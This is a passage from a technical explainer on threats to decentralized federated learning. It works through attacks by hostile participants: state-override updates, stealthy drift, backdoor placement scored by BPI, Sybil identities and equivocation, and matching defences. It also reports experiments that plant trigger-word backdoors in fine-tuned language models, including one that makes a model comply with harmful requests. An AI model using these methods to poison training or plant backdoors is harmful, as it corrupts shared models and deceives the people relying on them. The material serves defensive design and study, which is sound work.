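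A virtual private network (VPN) puts the nodes on a private network that outsiders can't easily reach. The insider is on that network too, since it has to exchange updates. Arkko and Farrell give the Stuxnet worm as an example of an attack that used USB ports to reach machines with no Internet connection.

End-to-end encryption does not help either, because A is one of the endpoints. Arkko more usefully suggests asking what each party needs to know to do its job. A needs only the average of its neighbours' updates, which secure aggregation can provide without revealing B's individual update. If B signs each update in a way that third parties can check, A can prove to others that B sent 120, but not that 120 was dishonest. Attested hardware comes closer to addressing the problem by tying a key to a particular program.

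### What an outsider could do without encryption

Encryption is still worth using despite these limits. In the hospitals' full mesh, each hospital averages its own update with the 11 it receives, giving each a weight of 1/12. Without encryption, an attacker at one hospital's Internet provider could replace all 11 incoming updates and control 11/12 of that hospital's average, compared with 2/12 for two insiders in the same network. The attacker could also read all 12 hospitals' updates, because that hospital sends its own update and receives the others over the same connection.

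With mutual TLS, the attacker at the provider can neither read updates nor insert its own. To do either, it has to break into a hospital's machine or steal a key, which takes more effort and may leave traces. Authentication also links each update to a key, which later defences need in order to count one update per member or shut out a member after an attack.

The provider can still see the length and timing of each message, though TLS hides its content. A 40-megabyte message of 32-bit numbers suggests a model with about ten million parameters. The gap between receiving updates and sending the next one shows roughly how long a hospital trains, which may hint at how much data it has. TLS allows an application to pad its messages to hide their length, but Rescorla warns that strong defences against traffic analysis add delay and extra traffic. Training updates are often all the same length,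 so padding them gains little.

The provider can also block messages. If it cuts off a hospital completely, that hospital trains only on its own data, but the provider cannot impersonate its neighbours.

### Changing neighbours and ports

Martínez Beltrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce these remaining risks in *Mitigating communications threats in decentralized federated learning through moving target defense*. They considered four attacks: eavesdropping, man-in-the-middle interception, network mapping, and the *eclipse attack*, which isolates a node and takes over its communications.

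Their module encrypts each model with AES, a standard fast cipher, and uses RSA to exchange the AES keys. A central controller checks each node's credentials when it joins, issues its certificate and renews its keys. The module also uses *moving target defence*, which keeps changing what an attacker has to target. Each node picks random neighbours every round, and regularly switches to a new network address and port after sending its neighbours an encrypted notice of the change.

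The researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits for an hour, first on eight single-board computers and then on 50 simulated nodes. They ran an eclipse attack on one node. Performance is the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100%. The other figures are averages per node.

| Measure | Nodes | No protection | Encryption | Encryption and moving targets |
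|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 8 | 97% | 94% | 92.5% |
| F1 score | 50 | 98.9% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| Processor use | 8 | 54.4% | 60.7% | 63% |
| Processor use | 50 | 62.4% | 66.1% | 68% |
| Network traffic | 8 | 110.1 MB | 185.1 MB | 226 MB |
| Network traffic | 50 | 429.9 MB | 448.4 MB | 480.8 MB |

The full module roughly doubled the traffic on the small network but added only 12% on the large one. AES makes a message only slightly longer, so most of the increase on the small network must come from something else.

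The experiment gives little evidence of how well the module works against an attack. The unprotected runs had no attacker, so they don't show how much damage an eclipse attack does without the module, or how much of the fall in F1 score came from the attack and how much from the protection. Martínez Beltrán and colleagues say the protection slowed processing. They did not test the other three attacks or crafted updates. The central controller also brings back a party that everyone must trust, which many groups choose peer-to-peer training to avoid.

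Changing neighbours may expose more nodes' updates to an insider. On a fixed graph where every node has three neighbours, an insider reads the updates of three nodes. If each of 50 nodes instead sends its update to three others at random each round, a given node has a 3/49 chance, or about 6%, of picking the insider in any one round and a 99.8% chance of picking it at least once in 100 rounds, so the insider receives updates from nearly every node. It also receives the encrypted notices of new addresses, because it is one of the intended recipients.

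### Stating the coverage

A design document that says only "all traffic is encrypted" invites readers to assume too much. For the 12 hospitals, it could say:

Links between hospitals use TLS 1.3, with certificates at both ends and 0-RTT switched off. An outsider without a member's key cannot read, change or forge an update on the network, but can still see when hospitals exchange updates and how large they are, and can delay or block them. The receiving hospital can read every update it gets, and TLS does not check how the sender produced it.

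The table below assumes the same configuration.

| Threat | Effect of transport encryption | Further protection |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider reads updates | Prevents it | Post-quantum key exchange, against later decryption of recorded traffic |
| Outsider changes or inserts updates | Receiver detects and rejects them | None needed |
| Outsider poses as a member | Prevents it, if both ends check keys against the member list | Careful issue of certificates |
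| Outsider replays a recorded message | Receiver rejects it | Keep 0-RTT off |
| Traffic analysis | Hides content, but not timing or length | Padding and regular sending times, at a cost in traffic |
| Outsider isolates a node | Stops forged messages, but not blocking | Alternative routes, and an alarm when several neighbours fall silent |
| Insiders surround a node | None | Control over who joins and who chooses neighbours |
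| Stolen traffic secret | That connection stays exposed | Regular new handshakes |
| Stolen long-term key | Earlier traffic stays secret if the nodes erased their temporary keys, but the thief can pose as the member | Short-lived certificates and a way to cancel them |
| Insider reads neighbours' updates | None | Secure aggregation |
| Insider sends crafted updates | None | Robust aggregation |
| Insider sends its own old update again | None, as it travels in a new, valid record | Round numbers and comparison with earlier updates |
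| Insider sends different versions to different neighbours | None, as each link is valid on its own | Signed updates that neighbours can compare |
| Free-rider sends an update without training | None | Checks on the work itself |

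## Estimating what one participant's crafted updates can do

A crafted update passes every check that TLS makes, so a designer needs to know how much harm it can do once a neighbour has decrypted and averaged it. The designer can calculate part of this from the mixing weights, which set how much of each neighbour's new model comes from the attacker. Finding out how well a disguised update works, and how far its effect spreads through the communication graph, mostly requires experiments.

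### The weight of one update

Suppose a node averages $m$ updates with equal weights, counting its own. Each update then has weight $1/m$. The *norm* of an update is its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the node accepts only updates with a norm of at most $C$, the attacker's update adds at most $C/m$ to the average, and swapping an honest update for a crafted one moves the average by at most

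$$\frac{2C}{m}.$$

Pasquini and colleagues compare designs using the factor $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of participants in the round for federated learning, but only the number of neighbours plus one for peer-to-peer training. An attacker on a ring therefore has a weight of 1/3 in each neighbour's average, whether the ring has 12 nodes or 1,000. The weight is 1/5 on a grid where every node has four neighbours, and 1/12 in the hospitals' full mesh. Sparse graphs reduce traffic but give each insider more influence over its neighbours.

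These estimates depend on the limit $C$, and plain averaging has no such limit. To raise a neighbour's average by 1, an insider adds $m$ to the number it would honestly have sent. With more neighbours it has to add a larger number, but a 32-bit floating-point value can go up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

### Replacing a neighbour's model

With no limit on size, an insider can choose its neighbour's new model exactly. Pasquini and colleagues call this the *state-override attack*. If $x^*$ is the model that the attacker wants the victim to have, and $u_a$ is the attacker's update, the attacker needs

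$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(u_a + \sum_{j \ne a} u_j\Big) = x^*, \qquad\text{so it sends}\qquad u_a = m\,x^* - \sum_{j \ne a} u_j .$$

The sum runs over the victim's own update and those of its honest neighbours. Subtracting it cancels those updates, and multiplying $x^*$ by $m$ offsets the later division by $m$.

Take a model with one parameter. The victim holds 1.0 after its local step, two honest neighbours send 1.2 and 0.8, and the attacker wants the victim to end up with 5. There are four inputs, so

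$$u_a = 4 \cdot 5 - (1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 17, \qquad \frac{1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 17}{4} = 5.$$

If the victim refused anything above 1.2, the attacker could raise the average only to 1.05. For a real model, the attacker repeats the same calculation for each parameter, which takes very little computing. Unequal mixing weights don't prevent the attack. The attacker subtracts the others' weighted contributions from its target and divides by its own weight, so with a lower weight it only has to send a larger number.

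To control the victim's result exactly, the attacker must see all of the victim's inputs, so it must be a neighbour of the victim and of all the victim's other neighbours. It must also send last. Otherwise it has to use the previous round's values, and its control is only approximate. If the three honest values added up to 2.7 in that earlier round, the attacker sends 17.3, and the victim ends up with 5.075.

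Averaging divides the attacker's error by $m$, so an attacker that can't see all of the victim's neighbours can guess the missing values. If it can't see the neighbour that sends 0.8 and assumes 1.0, it sends 16.8 and the victim gets 4.95. Guessing also gets easier during training, as the honest models grow more alike. A graph that hides some of the victim's neighbours from the attacker therefore makes the attack less exact but doesn't stop it.

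The hospitals' full mesh is ideal for the attacker because every hospital averages the same 12 updates, so one crafted update gives all of them the attacker's chosen model in a single round. The attacker could also give each hospital a different model by sending each one a different update. The threat-model sheet allows for two hostile hospitals, but one is enough to carry out either attack under plain averaging.

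The victim goes on training from the model it has been given, and its own data will start to pull the model back, so the attacker may have to repeat the attack. Pasquini and colleagues point out that it could use the attack to plant a backdoor or fill the model with random numbers. (Their main interest is in making the victim's next update reveal private data.)

A filter on size would reject a 17 among values close to 1, but filters do not remove an insider's influence completely. In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) tested their attacks against self-centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the receiver's model. A single Byzantine node could still lead the network to a model of its choice, or shut a chosen participant out of the training. They conclude that peer-to-peer learning is always less robust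 than federated learning, but that comparison covers only hostile participants. A hostile federated server can set every participant's model directly.

### Updates that stay within honest variation

Honest updates differ because nodes have different data and sample it randomly. An attacker can hide in this variation by adding changes that are too small to detect in any one round but accumulate over many, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) explain in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*.

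Suppose honest values scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker shifts its value by 0.5 in the same direction every round. In a single round this looks normal, since about a third of honest values are more than 1 away from the mean. Over 100 rounds the attacker's shifts add up to 50, while an honest node's random deviations partly cancel and typically total only about 10. Karimireddy and colleagues' defence uses this difference by averaging each node's updates over time.

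How far a persistent attacker can move the model depends on how much of the accumulated displacement honest training removes each round. With four inputs, a shift of 0.5 in one of them moves the average by 0.125 per round. If training removes half of the accumulated displacement each round, the displacement levels off at 0.25. If it removes only 1%, the displacement levels off at 12.5.

Simulations in *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) gave a similar result for robust aggregation rules. Many worked well in the short term, but small, targeted disturbances eventually made training diverge.

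A backdoor exploits the same weakness. Honest data rarely contain the trigger, so honest training is unlikely to correct the model's response to it directly, and an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. Syros and colleagues demonstrated this with 30 nodes training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. One hostile node put the trigger on 0.5% of its training images, or about eight pictures, and the backdoor took hold across the network. Because the node didn't amplify its updates, a check for unusually large ones would probably have missed the attack.

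### How an attacker's influence spreads

The factor $1/m$ accounts only for the attacker's effect on its neighbours in one round. Those neighbours then pass on part of that effect. To estimate the total effect, Gabrielli and Tolomei define *Byzantine Placement Influence* (BPI), a score for a set of nodes that an attacker might take over.

They assume that each Byzantine node adds the same push to its update in every round. Averaging spreads the push according to the mixing weights. After one round, the share of node $k$'s push that has reached node $i$ is $W_{ik}$. After $t$ rounds it is the corresponding entry of $W^t$, the mixing matrix multiplied by itself $t$ times, which adds up all the routes of $t$ steps from $k$ to $i$. For a set $\mathcal{B}$ of Byzantine nodes, a set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest ones and a run of $T$ rounds, the score is

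$$\Phi_T(W,\mathcal{B}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}}\ \sum_{k \in \mathcal{B}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}.$$

In words, it is the average amount of push that has built up in an honest node by the end of the run.

The three-node line A–B–C makes a small example. Under the neighbour-count rule (also known as Metropolis weights), its mixing matrix and the square of that matrix are

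$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3\\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5/9 & 1/3 & 1/9\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3\\ 1/9 & 1/3 & 5/9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After two rounds, each honest node holds part of the latest push, averaged once, and part of the earlier push, averaged twice.

| Byzantine node | Honest node | From the latest push | From the earlier push | Total |
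|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (middle) | A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B (middle) | C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A (end) | B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A (end) | C | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The middle node therefore scores 2/3, and an end node scores (2/3 + 1/9)/2 = 7/18, or about 0.39. B is as exposed to an attacker at A as A would be to one at B, so the whole difference comes from C, which is two steps from A.

The middle node has an advantage only in the early rounds, because these weights eventually give every node the same influence. Over 30 rounds, it scores 10 and an end node scores 9.5. With equal weights, however, a well-connected node has a lasting advantage.

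The score doesn't account for honest nodes' local training between averagings. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) models a backdoor as an infection from which nodes partly recover, since local training tends to overwrite parameters that the ordinary task doesn't need. A node's contamination then depends on its distance from the attacker. If local training in the three-node line erases half of the accumulated push each round, the middle node's score never exceeds 0.67 and an end node's never exceeds 0.42, however long training lasts. Position now makes a permanent difference because much of the push fades before it reaches the far end.

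BPI scores a set of nodes together, which matters when their reach overlaps. On a ring of 12, two adjacent Byzantine nodes have only two honest neighbours in total and score 0.067 after one round. If the two are not adjacent, they score 0.133. In a full mesh all positions are equivalent, so none of the 12 hospitals is especially dangerous because of its position. The hospitals would have to reconsider this if they removed links to reduce traffic.

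### Experiments on placement

An attacker who can compromise five of 50 nodes has 2,118,760 possible sets to choose from. Testing each set in a training run would be impractical, but BPI can be computed from only the graph, the weights and the number of rounds. Gabrielli and Tolomei's search adds the node that raises the BPI score most, repeats this until it has five nodes, and then swaps nodes one at a time for as long as a swap improves the score.

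They tested the results on 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, over 30 rounds. The nodes trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which the researchers divided evenly. The Byzantine nodes stamped a white square on a fifth of their images and relabelled them as zeros, but otherwise trained normally. The six types of graph had about the same number of links, an average of four or five per node. The figures are attack success rates at honest nodes, averaged over five runs.

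| Graph | Random placement | Nodes with most neighbours | Placement by BPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully linked groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (ten groups, each linked to four others) | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few hubs with many links) | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Five communities, with unevenly connected members | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| Core–periphery (ten core nodes, 40 outer ones) | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
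| Geometric (links to nearby nodes) | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

On the core–periphery graph, careful placement raised the success rate from 17.0% to 60.6%. The estimates are rough because they come from only five runs, but their 95% confidence intervals (plus or minus 9.8 and 5.7 points) are far apart. On the dragonfly graph, where all nodes have similar positions, the gain is within the margin of error. Choosing the nodes with the most neighbours therefore helps the attacker only if the graph has hubs.

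Placement mattered less when the attacker only wanted to lower accuracy. On the core–periphery graph, accuracy fell by 13.1 percentage points with random placement and by 20.8 with BPI. Each Byzantine node there added a push 64 times the norm of its own model. A push that large does damage from almost any position in the graph, so this result is weak evidence about a careful attacker.

Poor placement of attackers can also make a defence look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier test of BALANCE, a robust aggregation rule that ignores updates too far from the receiver's own, with 20 nodes and four attackers. On a random graph, the backdoor success rate was 39.2% with the original placement and 99.8% with the attackers at the positions BPI picked. On a ring, the rate rose from 16.0% to 82.4%. A security test that places attackers at random may therefore underestimate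 what they could do from better positions.

The experiments assume that the graph never changes and that the attacker knows all of it. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when links and nodes fail after the attacker has chosen its positions. The test used 25 nodes, five of them hostile, training on pictures of clothing. On a geometric graph, the most damaging placement cut the honest nodes' accuracy to 21.9% when failures were rare but only to 27.6% when they were common. On a sparse graph with hubs, random placement did the most damage in all but the mildest of the four failure settings.

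The same study shows that attacking from the most central nodes doesn't always do the most damage. On the geometric graph without failures, honest accuracy was 34.3% with the attackers at the most central nodes, 21.4% with random placement and 19.9% when the attackers were spread out. The most central nodes tend to be close together, so their influence overlaps. On uniformly random graphs, where most nodes have similar positions, placement made little difference.

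### Hubs and amplified updates

Syros and colleagues combined good placement with larger updates. In their main experiment, 60 nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits, and three of them (5%) were hostile. The hostile nodes put the trigger on half of their training images and multiplied their updates by ten. The average node had 12 neighbours, so each update had a weight of about 1/13, and multiplying by ten made up for most of this dilution.

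When the models had reached 90–93% accuracy on ordinary digits, attackers at well-connected nodes were about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. By 97% accuracy, the backdoor worked very well wherever the attackers were. Placement mostly affected how soon the backdoor spread, much like the head start in the three-node line. An attacker who could see only 20% of the network eventually reached 98% success, compared with 99% for one who could see all of it.

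The researchers also compared three types of graph and found the scale-free one most vulnerable, which they attribute to its hubs. But its nodes had 19.2 neighbours on average, compared with 12 in the small-world graph (mostly local links with a few long ones) and 5.5 in the random graph, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hubs from that of having more links. Gabrielli and Tolomei's results are better evidence about hubs because their graphs had similar numbers of links. In those graphs too, an attacker gained a great deal from choosing hubs.

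The results are averages over three runs, all on one physical machine. They also include the hostile nodes' own models, which in a network of 60 can add at most a few percentage points to the success rate. Neither point casts much doubt on a rate of 99%, but the tenfold amplification does limit what the experiment shows, because a network that restricts the size of updates would face a weaker attack.

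### A backdoor tested under nine aggregation rules

In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) designed an attack that needs neither amplified updates nor false labels. Their main test used short recordings of spoken commands, with a cough as the trigger. The hostile nodes have pairs of recordings of the word "stop", with and without a cough, all correctly labelled. During training, they measure how the cough changes the model's internal representation of the sound. They then teach the model to answer "stop" whenever the same change appears in its representation of another word.

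Ten nodes in a full mesh, three of them malicious, trained for 20 rounds under each of nine aggregation rules. The attack success rate averaged 51.2% across the rules. Accuracy on ordinary recordings was 96.3%, less than 0.1 percentage points lower than in a run without an attack.

No rule gave a result close to that average. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time under five of them, including plain averaging, and less than 2% of the time under the other four. This split doesn't hold for other kinds of data. Under Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, the attack succeeded 0.5% of the time on speech but 78.6% of the time on the titles of online posts. A designer should use the result for the particular rule and type of data rather than the average.

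The average is more useful for comparing different set-ups, as in these further tests on speech.

| Set-up | Mean attack success | Accuracy on ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nodes, three malicious, full mesh | 51.2% | 96.3% |
| One malicious node instead of three | 1.1% | 96.3% |
| Five malicious nodes instead of three | 81.6% | 96.3% |
| Ring instead of a full mesh | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Random graph with six neighbours on average | 55.3% | 96.2% |
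| 20 nodes, six malicious | 33.7% | 95.1% |
| 50 nodes, 15 malicious | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Very uneven data | 11.3% | 64.7% |

The success rate rises from almost nothing to about half as the share of malicious nodes grows from one in ten to three in ten. Two hostile hospitals out of 12 fall within this range, so the consortium cannot tell from the experiment whether to expect a negligible risk or a serious one.

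The drop to 6.0% with 50 nodes is harder to explain, because the malicious nodes still made up 30% of the network and, in a full mesh, had the same combined weight as before. Feng and Stiller suggest that models drift further apart in a larger network. The attack might also need more rounds in a larger network. With ten nodes and plain averaging, its success rate rose from 3.7% after five rounds to 31.4% after ten and 95.4% after 20. On a different task, detecting malware from a computer's activity, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time with 50 nodes.

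Uneven data weakened Feng and Stiller's attack but strengthened that of Syros and colleagues. The honest updates differed more from one another when data were uneven, so Syros and colleagues' amplified updates could overpower them. Feng and Stiller's malicious nodes sent updates of ordinary strength, and uneven data seem to have slowed learning of both the backdoor and the ordinary task. The effect probably depends on the attack, so a consortium whose members have very different patients can't count on uneven data for protection.

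### What small models show about large ones

Most of these experiments used models small enough to train on an ordinary computer, but some of the findings apply to models of any size. The state-override calculation treats each parameter separately, so it works equally well for one parameter or ten billion. The mixing weights also dilute a crafted update in the same way whatever the model. However, the success rates and the number of rounds an attack needs depend on the task and the training method, so they can't be inferred from tests on a digit classifier.

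*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on larger models. Sixteen nodes fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B, language models with about seven and eight billion parameters. The nodes kept the original parameters fixed and exchanged *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters. Each node had three neighbours, so the single attacker had a weight of 1/4 in each neighbour's average. The attacker trained its adapter to make the model refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

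By the end of 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused between 48% and 63% of such requests, depending on the model and dataset. The worst-affected honest node refused 78%, compared with 5% without an attacker. A standard measure of prediction error on ordinary text hardly changed. Results varied a lot between the three runs of each test, and in one run the neighbours refused only 31%.

For about the first ten rounds, the neighbours' models refused requests no more often than they would have without an attacker, so a ten-round trial would not have revealed the attack. The test is also fairly easy for the attacker, because chat models can already refuse requests. Training them to do something new might take longer.

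The $1/m$ bound doesn't apply to *pipeline parallelism*, in which each node holds a different part of the model and passes its results to the next. The nodes don't average their parts, so an attacker has complete control over its own. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), an attacker held one of the four parts of a billion-parameter language model while the group fine-tuned it on financial conversations. When a harmful request included the trigger word, the finished model complied 94% of the time, compared with 20% after normal fine-tuning. The model learned its financial task almost as well as before, and further safety training reduced the backdoor's success only to about 60%.

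Both experiments fine-tuned existing models, so they don't show what an insider could do to a large model that a network trains from scratch, as in the 72-billion-parameter run of Lidin and colleagues. The heavy compression in that run might discard an attacker's small shifts, or it might discard the honest participants' changes that would have corrected them. Anyone planning such a run would need to test this with the same compression and number of local steps, and for long enough to get past a quiet period like the one Biswas and colleagues observed.

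## Deciding who may join and making each participant send one version

The damage estimates so far take the number of hostile nodes as given. In a real network, that number depends on who can obtain an identity and how many one person can get. The damage also depends on whether an insider has to send all its neighbours the same update. TLS neither controls who gets identities, or how many, nor requires an insider's updates to match, so the training protocol has to do both.

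### What an identity proves

A node can create its own identity by generating a key pair. Other nodes identify it by its public key or by a hash of that key (a short fingerprint that changes if the key does). The key only lets them check that they are dealing with the same holder as before, and the holder can generate another pair in a fraction of a second.

A certificate also shows that some authority admitted the key's holder. Its value depends on what the authority checked. An office that telephones a hospital's management before signing has established much more than a server that signs every request. But even a careful authority can't certify that a member will train honestly.

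In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker runs many identities that look like separate participants. Douceur (2002) observed in *The Sybil Attack* that most earlier research had tried to make identities persistent and hard to forge. A hash of a public key is both, but it doesn't show that two identities belong to different people.

Suppose a node has three honest neighbours and accepts a link from anyone. Its own value is 1.0 after the local step, and the honest neighbours send 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. An attacker connects under one or more free identities and sends 5 from each.

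| Attacker's identities | Attacker's share of the inputs | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5/9 | 3.2 | 5 |

With five identities, the attacker controls a majority of the victim's eight neighbours, and even the median, which ignores a few extreme values, gives the attacker's number. In a network with 1,000 honest nodes, those five identities are less than 0.5% of the total. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a limit on hostile nodes can hold for the whole network but fail around one victim.

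Choosing neighbours at random forces the attacker to create more identities, but this doesn't help if creating them takes no effort. In a network of 50 honest nodes and 150 Sybils, a node that picks three neighbours at random has an 85% chance of drawing at least two Sybils.

### Making identities costly

Douceur reasoned that strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. One such test is a *proof of work*. The challenger picks a large random number $y$ and asks for two values, $x$ and $z$, such that a hash of all three ends in $n$ zero bits:

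$$\mathrm{LSB}_n\big(\mathrm{hash}(x \,|\, y \,|\, z)\big) = 0.$$

Here $\mathrm{LSB}_n$ means the last $n$ bits. With $n = 20$, finding an answer takes about a million attempts on average, while checking it takes one.

Douceur proved that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest node the network wants to admit can pass such tests as $\rho$ nodes. He also proved that one machine can pass repeatedly under new names unless everyone takes the test at the same time. In a network that admits anyone with a consumer GPU, an attacker who rents 200 GPUs for an hour could join as 200 participants and then return most of the GPUs.

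Existing members could vouch for new ones, but if $q$ vouchers are enough, $q$ hostile members can admit any number of fake members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers by approach and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

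This conclusion applies to preventing extra identities altogether. A network that can tolerate a few extra identities only needs to make them hard to obtain. For example, if an aggregation rule withstands attacks when a quarter of all identities are hostile, and each attacker can obtain five identities, the rule withstands attackers who make up a twentieth of the participants.

Requiring a deposit, or *stake*, for each identity sets a direct price on joining, so ten identities cost ten deposits. The network can confiscate a deposit if its holder breaks the rules. If a node's mixing weight also depends on its deposit, a participant gains nothing by splitting one deposit among ten identities, but influence then goes to whoever has the most money. Confiscation also requires proof of wrongdoing, which is much easier to obtain for some offences than for others.

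Another option is to limit each identity's links. In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) allowed each node at most eight neighbours in their standard tests. This stops one identity from connecting to everyone, but an attacker can get round the limit by creating more identities. Their system, SybilWall, therefore also gives less weight to neighbours whose models look suspiciously alike. Nodes pass on information about models from elsewhere in the network, so a victim with only one Sybil neighbour can still notice that its model resembles others.

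In Werthenbach and Pouwelse's experiments, attackers with fewer Sybils had more success, so creating large numbers of them no longer helped. However, the researchers assume that an attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil. Someone with enough GPUs could do so and make the models look less alike.

### How HPE's Swarm Learning admits members

Vetted membership avoids most of these difficulties by bringing back an authority. Swarm Learning, a system from the technology company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), is a well-known example in medicine. HPE now offers it only as a community edition. Han, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Swarm Learning*, describe how a new training node joins:

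1. It obtains a licence from a licence server.
2. It obtains an identity document from a server running SPIRE, a program that checks machines and issues identities to them.
3. It registers with one of the nodes that maintain a shared ledger.
4. It starts a file server, through which it will share its parameters, and announces that it is ready.
5. It starts training.

When several organisations take part, HPE's *Running Swarm Learning with Spire* recommends that each run its own SPIRE server. The organisations exchange files that let each server recognise identities issued by the others. This keeps strangers out, but a hostile organisation could still issue valid identities to as many of its own machines as the licences allow. A consortium should therefore give each organisation a fixed weight, however many certificates it holds.

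The ledger is a private blockchain, a record that several machines keep in identical copies. According to Han and colleagues, it holds only information such as the model's state and training progress, not the parameters. Shammar, Cui and Al-qaness (2025), in *Swarm Learning*, agree in one passage but say in another that nodes download the initial model from the blockchain. Han and colleagues' measurements support their description. In a test with four training nodes, the node that maintained the ledger received 29 megabytes, while each training node received between 8.8 and 17.8 gigabytes.

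The ledger's main purpose is to give all nodes a consistent view of the system without a central coordinator, according to HPE's *Frequently asked questions*. The system does not preserve the ledger by default, so a consortium that wants to use it as evidence has to configure permanent storage.

Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, write that the blockchain provides "robust measures against dishonest participants". It helps exclude unauthorised people because only approved participants can carry out transactions. But an approved member's crafted parameters still enter the average like anyone else's. HPE uses a weighted mean by default. In its FAQ, it recommends the two median-based alternatives for complex models and biased data, but does not mention attackers. It also explains there what happens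 when a node is slow, disconnected or new, but gives no procedure for a hostile node.

Han and colleagues tested mild misbehaviour by giving one member wrong labels for half of its data. Accuracy held up on chest X-rays and small photographs. On film reviews, it was about 80%, compared with 86% for central training on the same data. These results apply to a careless member, but one who designs updates to do harm could do much more damage.

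*SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding trust scores to Swarm Learning. An elected leader compares members' parameters, lowers the scores of those far from the rest and excludes members whose scores fall too low. The tests used three nodes, one of them malicious, on small colour images. Justine and colleagues report improvements of about 25% under attack, but their figures don't show that the defence caused the improvements. Without SwarmShield, accuracy was between 57% and 59% with or without an attack, so the attacks did almost no damage. With SwarmShield, accuracy was 58% without an attack and about 71% under attack, and undoing the attacks' damage can't explain that rise of 13 percentage points.

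### Different versions for different neighbours

Vetting limits how many identities an attacker has, but a single admitted node can still send its neighbours different versions of what should be one update, which is called *equivocation*. In the line A–B–C from earlier, A holds 3, B holds 12 and C holds 6. With equal weights and an honest B, A moves to 7.5 and C to 9. If B instead sends 21 to A and 0 to C, A moves to 12 and C to 3.

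Both messages pass every TLS check because each link has its own keys. A and C would have to compare what they received to find the discrepancy, and TLS would not help them prove what B sent. The two ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect its records, so A could have produced a record containing 21 itself. B's signature in the handshake proves that B took part in the connection, but it doesn't cover the data sent afterwards.

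B therefore needs to sign the update itself. The signature should cover:

- the name of the training run
- the round number
- B's identity
- a hash of the exact bytes that B sends, after compression

Only B's private key can produce this signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. B therefore can't plausibly deny that its key signed the update, a property called *non-repudiation*. B should also compress its update once for everyone, because compressing it separately for each link could produce different bytes and look like equivocation.

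The round number stops other nodes from passing off B's old update as a new one. B itself can still sign an old update again with a new round number. Neighbours can catch an exact copy by keeping hashes of earlier updates, but B could defeat that check by changing a single parameter.

### Comparing hashes

The simplest check is for neighbours to exchange the signed hashes they received. Two different hashes signed by B for the same round prove equivocation, and whoever finds them can show them to everyone else. In the 12-hospital mesh, each hospital sends the other 11 a list of 11 signed hashes. At about 100 bytes per hash, the lists total about 145 kilobytes a round across the network, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the updates if each is 40 megabytes.

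Hospitals can compare hashes before averaging, which keeps conflicting updates out but delays training. Comparing them afterwards avoids the delay, but the hospitals will already have used a conflicting update by the time they discover it.

In a sparse graph, B's neighbours may have no link to one another, so they need another route for the hashes. SybilWall lets any node pass on another's signed data, because the carrier cannot change the data without invalidating the signature. Werthenbach and Pouwelse still assume that every node sends all its neighbours the same model, and leave it to other protocols to enforce this.

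A single exchange may not be enough if insiders cooperate. Suppose B sends one version to all ten honest hospitals but gives a signed second version to its accomplice, C. During the exchange, C shows this second version only to A. A has proof of equivocation and rejects B's update, while the other nine see nothing wrong and use it. All ten can be sure of making the same decision only if A forwards the proof and the others wait for it.

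### Reliable broadcast

*Reliable broadcast* is a protocol that makes all honest nodes accept the same message or none at all. Li and colleagues use it in DFL-C, a system for peer-to-peer training over unreliable networks. It requires $N \ge 3F + 1$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $F$ the number of Byzantine ones. For 12 hospitals and two insiders, the usual form of the protocol works like this:

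1. B sends its update to every hospital.
2. Each hospital sends all the others an "echo" of what it received.
3. A hospital that collects ten matching echoes sends everyone a "ready" message. It also does so after receiving three such messages, because at least one of them must come from an honest hospital.
4. A hospital accepts the update after five "ready" messages.

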